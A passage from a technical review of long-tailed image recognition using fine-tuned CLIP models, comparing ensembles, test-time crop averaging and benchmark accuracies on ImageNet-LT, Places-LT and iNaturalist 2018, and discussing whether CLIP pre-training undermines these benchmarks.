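If the first ensemble also reached about 79.6%, the variety of pre-trained models would be irrelevant. If the second did but the first did not, separate pre-training would matter, but the source of the data would not. Only an advantage for the third would suggest that differences between the pre-training datasets contribute. Even then, the gain might come from the models making more varied mistakes, so the test would also need to check whether the low-q classes gained more than the others. The individual models would need equal accuracy, since MetaCLIP alone is already better than CLIP.

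Chen and colleagues report neither of the first two ensembles. Their appendix uses another light fine-tuning method to repeat the comparison of one, two and three models, but every added model again comes from a new source. They report that on Places-LT, the accuracy of zero-shot CLIP and zero-shot OpenCLIP on a given class differed by 10.4 points on average. After fine-tuning with logit adjustment, the average difference was 3.5 points. Without the same figure for two fine-tunings of one CLIP, it is unclear how much of the remaining difference comes from pre-training.

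The closest available substitute is a test in LIFT+, in which Shi, Wei and Li took five slightly different crops of each test image, ran the same network on all of them and averaged the logits. Accuracy on ImageNet-LT rose from 77.0% to 78.3%, and few-shot accuracy from 71.7% to 73.4%. One network with one pre-training source therefore gained about half as much as Chen and colleagues did with three. This comparison is only a rough guide because all five predictions come from the same model. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues similarly found that averaging the weights of several models fine-tuned from one CLIP model beats a single fully fine-tuned model.

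The three sources may also not vary the supposed confounder enough. Wen and colleagues found that web datasets largely share the same rare classes. If a class is rare in all three collections, each model will have the same weakness, and averaging will not remove it.

### Benchmark results with pre-trained models

Fine-tuned CLIP models now score far above networks trained on the benchmarks alone. The table gives overall accuracy in per cent for vision transformers of the same size. LiVT is a strong method that does not use CLIP, and ImageNet-21k is a larger labelled version of ImageNet.

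| Method | Pre-trained model | ImageNet-LT | Places-LT | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiVT | no CLIP | 60.9 | 40.8 | 76.1 |
| LIFT+ | CLIP | 77.0 | 51.5 | 79.2 |
| LIFT+, five crops | CLIP | 78.3 | 52.1 | 80.5 |
| LIFT+, five crops | ImageNet-21k | – | 49.0 | 82.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | three CLIP models | 79.6 | 53.0 | 82.0 |

The three-model average needs about three times as much computation per image as a single network. LIFT remains a standard point of comparison. For example, *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, from October 2026, follows LIFT's protocol for fine-tuning CLIP and compares its results with LIFT's.

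CLIP helps much less on iNaturalist 2018 than on ImageNet-LT and Places-LT. *SciLT* (2026) finds the same pattern and attributes it to iNaturalist's roughly 8,000 closely related species, whereas the other two datasets contain familiar objects and scenes. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on iNaturalist is only about 4%, which fits this explanation because a pre-trained model helps most when it can already recognize the classes.

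That is also the main objection to these scores. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) argues that CLIP has already seen the tail concepts "in abundance", so its results do not show meaningful progress on long-tailed learning. The thesis is wrong to call CLIP's training data balanced, given the counts by Wen and colleagues, but its objection does not depend on that, because a class that is relatively rare on the web can still have thousands of images there, compared with five in ImageNet-LT. Shi, Wei and Li leave out ImageNet-LT results for models pre-trained on ImageNet-21k for a similar reason: the classes overlap.

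Researchers therefore continue to work without CLIP. *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* (2026) trains its networks from scratch on CIFAR-100-LT and ImageNet-LT, then applies standard post-hoc logit adjustment. Pre-training has changed the features far more than it has changed the correction for class counts. LIFT+, CUE and the causal method of Chen and colleagues all use the same offset, log π_y, during fine-tuning.
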